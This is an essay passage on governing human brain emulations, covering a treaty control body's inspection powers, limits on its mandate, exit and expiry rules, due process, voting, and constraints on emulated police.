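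In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that humanity might invent a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen. He compares this to drawing a black ball from an urn of possible inventions. He argues that to survive it, the world would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals and stronger global governance to stop states. His most extreme illustration has everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. He does not recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that such powers could help a despot.

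Hanson objected that a united world can make a fatal mistake everywhere at once, leaving nobody outside it to do better. Emulation is also a poor example of a black ball, because a single illegal emulation in a basement endangers nobody except perhaps the emulation itself. But Bostrom and Shulman argue that someone could secretly imprison, torture or murder digital minds on a private computer, so society needs something like child protection services for them and must be able to monitor any machine that could hold one. The welfare of emulations may turn out to be the strongest reason for giving a control body intrusive powers, but governments should be suspicious of that reason because a tyrant could easily use it to justify the same powers.

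### Limits on the control body

Chomanski doubts that any single protector would deserve trust, because regulators are as selfish and ignorant as the people they regulate, and companies that want licences will try to capture the office that grants them. Several studies found that child protection investigations did not improve children's wellbeing. Chomanski would let emulations pay competing agencies to protect them, or choose their own citizenship so that countries would compete for their taxes.

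This helps an emulation with savings and a good lawyer much more than one whose captor controls its only connection to the outside world, or one whose wages barely cover its computer. Emulated animals could not use it, though Chomanski suggests letting other people sue for them and keep part of the damages. Competition could also favour the countries with the weakest rules. The treaty could keep the useful part by giving every licensed emulation a right to move between inspected sites in several countries, provided that the old site deletes its copy with the emulation's consent.

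States also need a way to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea used that clause while developing nuclear weapons. A longer notice period, with inspections continuing until it ends, would still let members leave a body that had become oppressive, but would prevent a cheating state from leaving quickly.

The body needs a narrow mandate, but keeping it narrow is hard. Inspectors who can see inside computers will find tax fraud, illegal gambling and banned books, and governments will ask for the details. The treaty should forbid inspectors from passing on anything except evidence about human emulation or a threat to somebody's life. This restriction would also make it easier for states with military secrets to admit inspectors.

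Power is safer when different institutions hold it, so separate institutions should carry out inspections, grant licences and hold the keys to stored brain files. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading AI data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Spreading emulation sites in the same way would stop one host government from seizing everything, although each additional site is another place to steal a file from.

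Expiry dates limit a body's power less than they seem to, because members can remove them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to end or come up for renewal after 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An emulation treaty could let the body's search powers lapse every ten years unless two-thirds of members voted to renew them. But the ban on killing or enslaving emulations should have no expiry date, or thousands of people could lose their legal protection because a conference ended in deadlock.

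Courts have sometimes restrained even the Security Council. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because he had never had a fair chance to answer the accusations. The UN created an independent ombudsperson for such complaints the next year. An emulation facing deletion should have at least as much protection, including a lawyer and an automatic stay until a judge has heard its case. It could not count on voters to protect it, because respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* expected only limited public support for full civil rights within ten years of the first digital mind.

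Voting rights are harder to settle, since anyone who could copy himself a million times could win an election if each copy had a vote. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if those copies have the same moral status as everyone else. The copies could share a single vote and still keep every protection against harm.

The firmest limits should apply to emulated police. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any automated security force. The control body could go further and bar emulations from carrying weapons, making arrests or holding encryption keys. If it ever relaxed that rule, it should use emulations of many different people as officers. If each person has an independent 1% chance of refusing a murderous order, emulating 20 people instead of one raises the chance of at least one refusal from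 1% to 18%, still far below that of a human force.

A ban on resetting emulations against their will may do more to limit the body's power. The police Shulman describes stay loyal only because they are constantly reset. If officers had a right to continue without being reset, they would accumulate memories and doubts of their own, and the force would slowly become more like an ordinary one. Emulated treaty inspectors would have the same right and could refuse any erasure of their memories.
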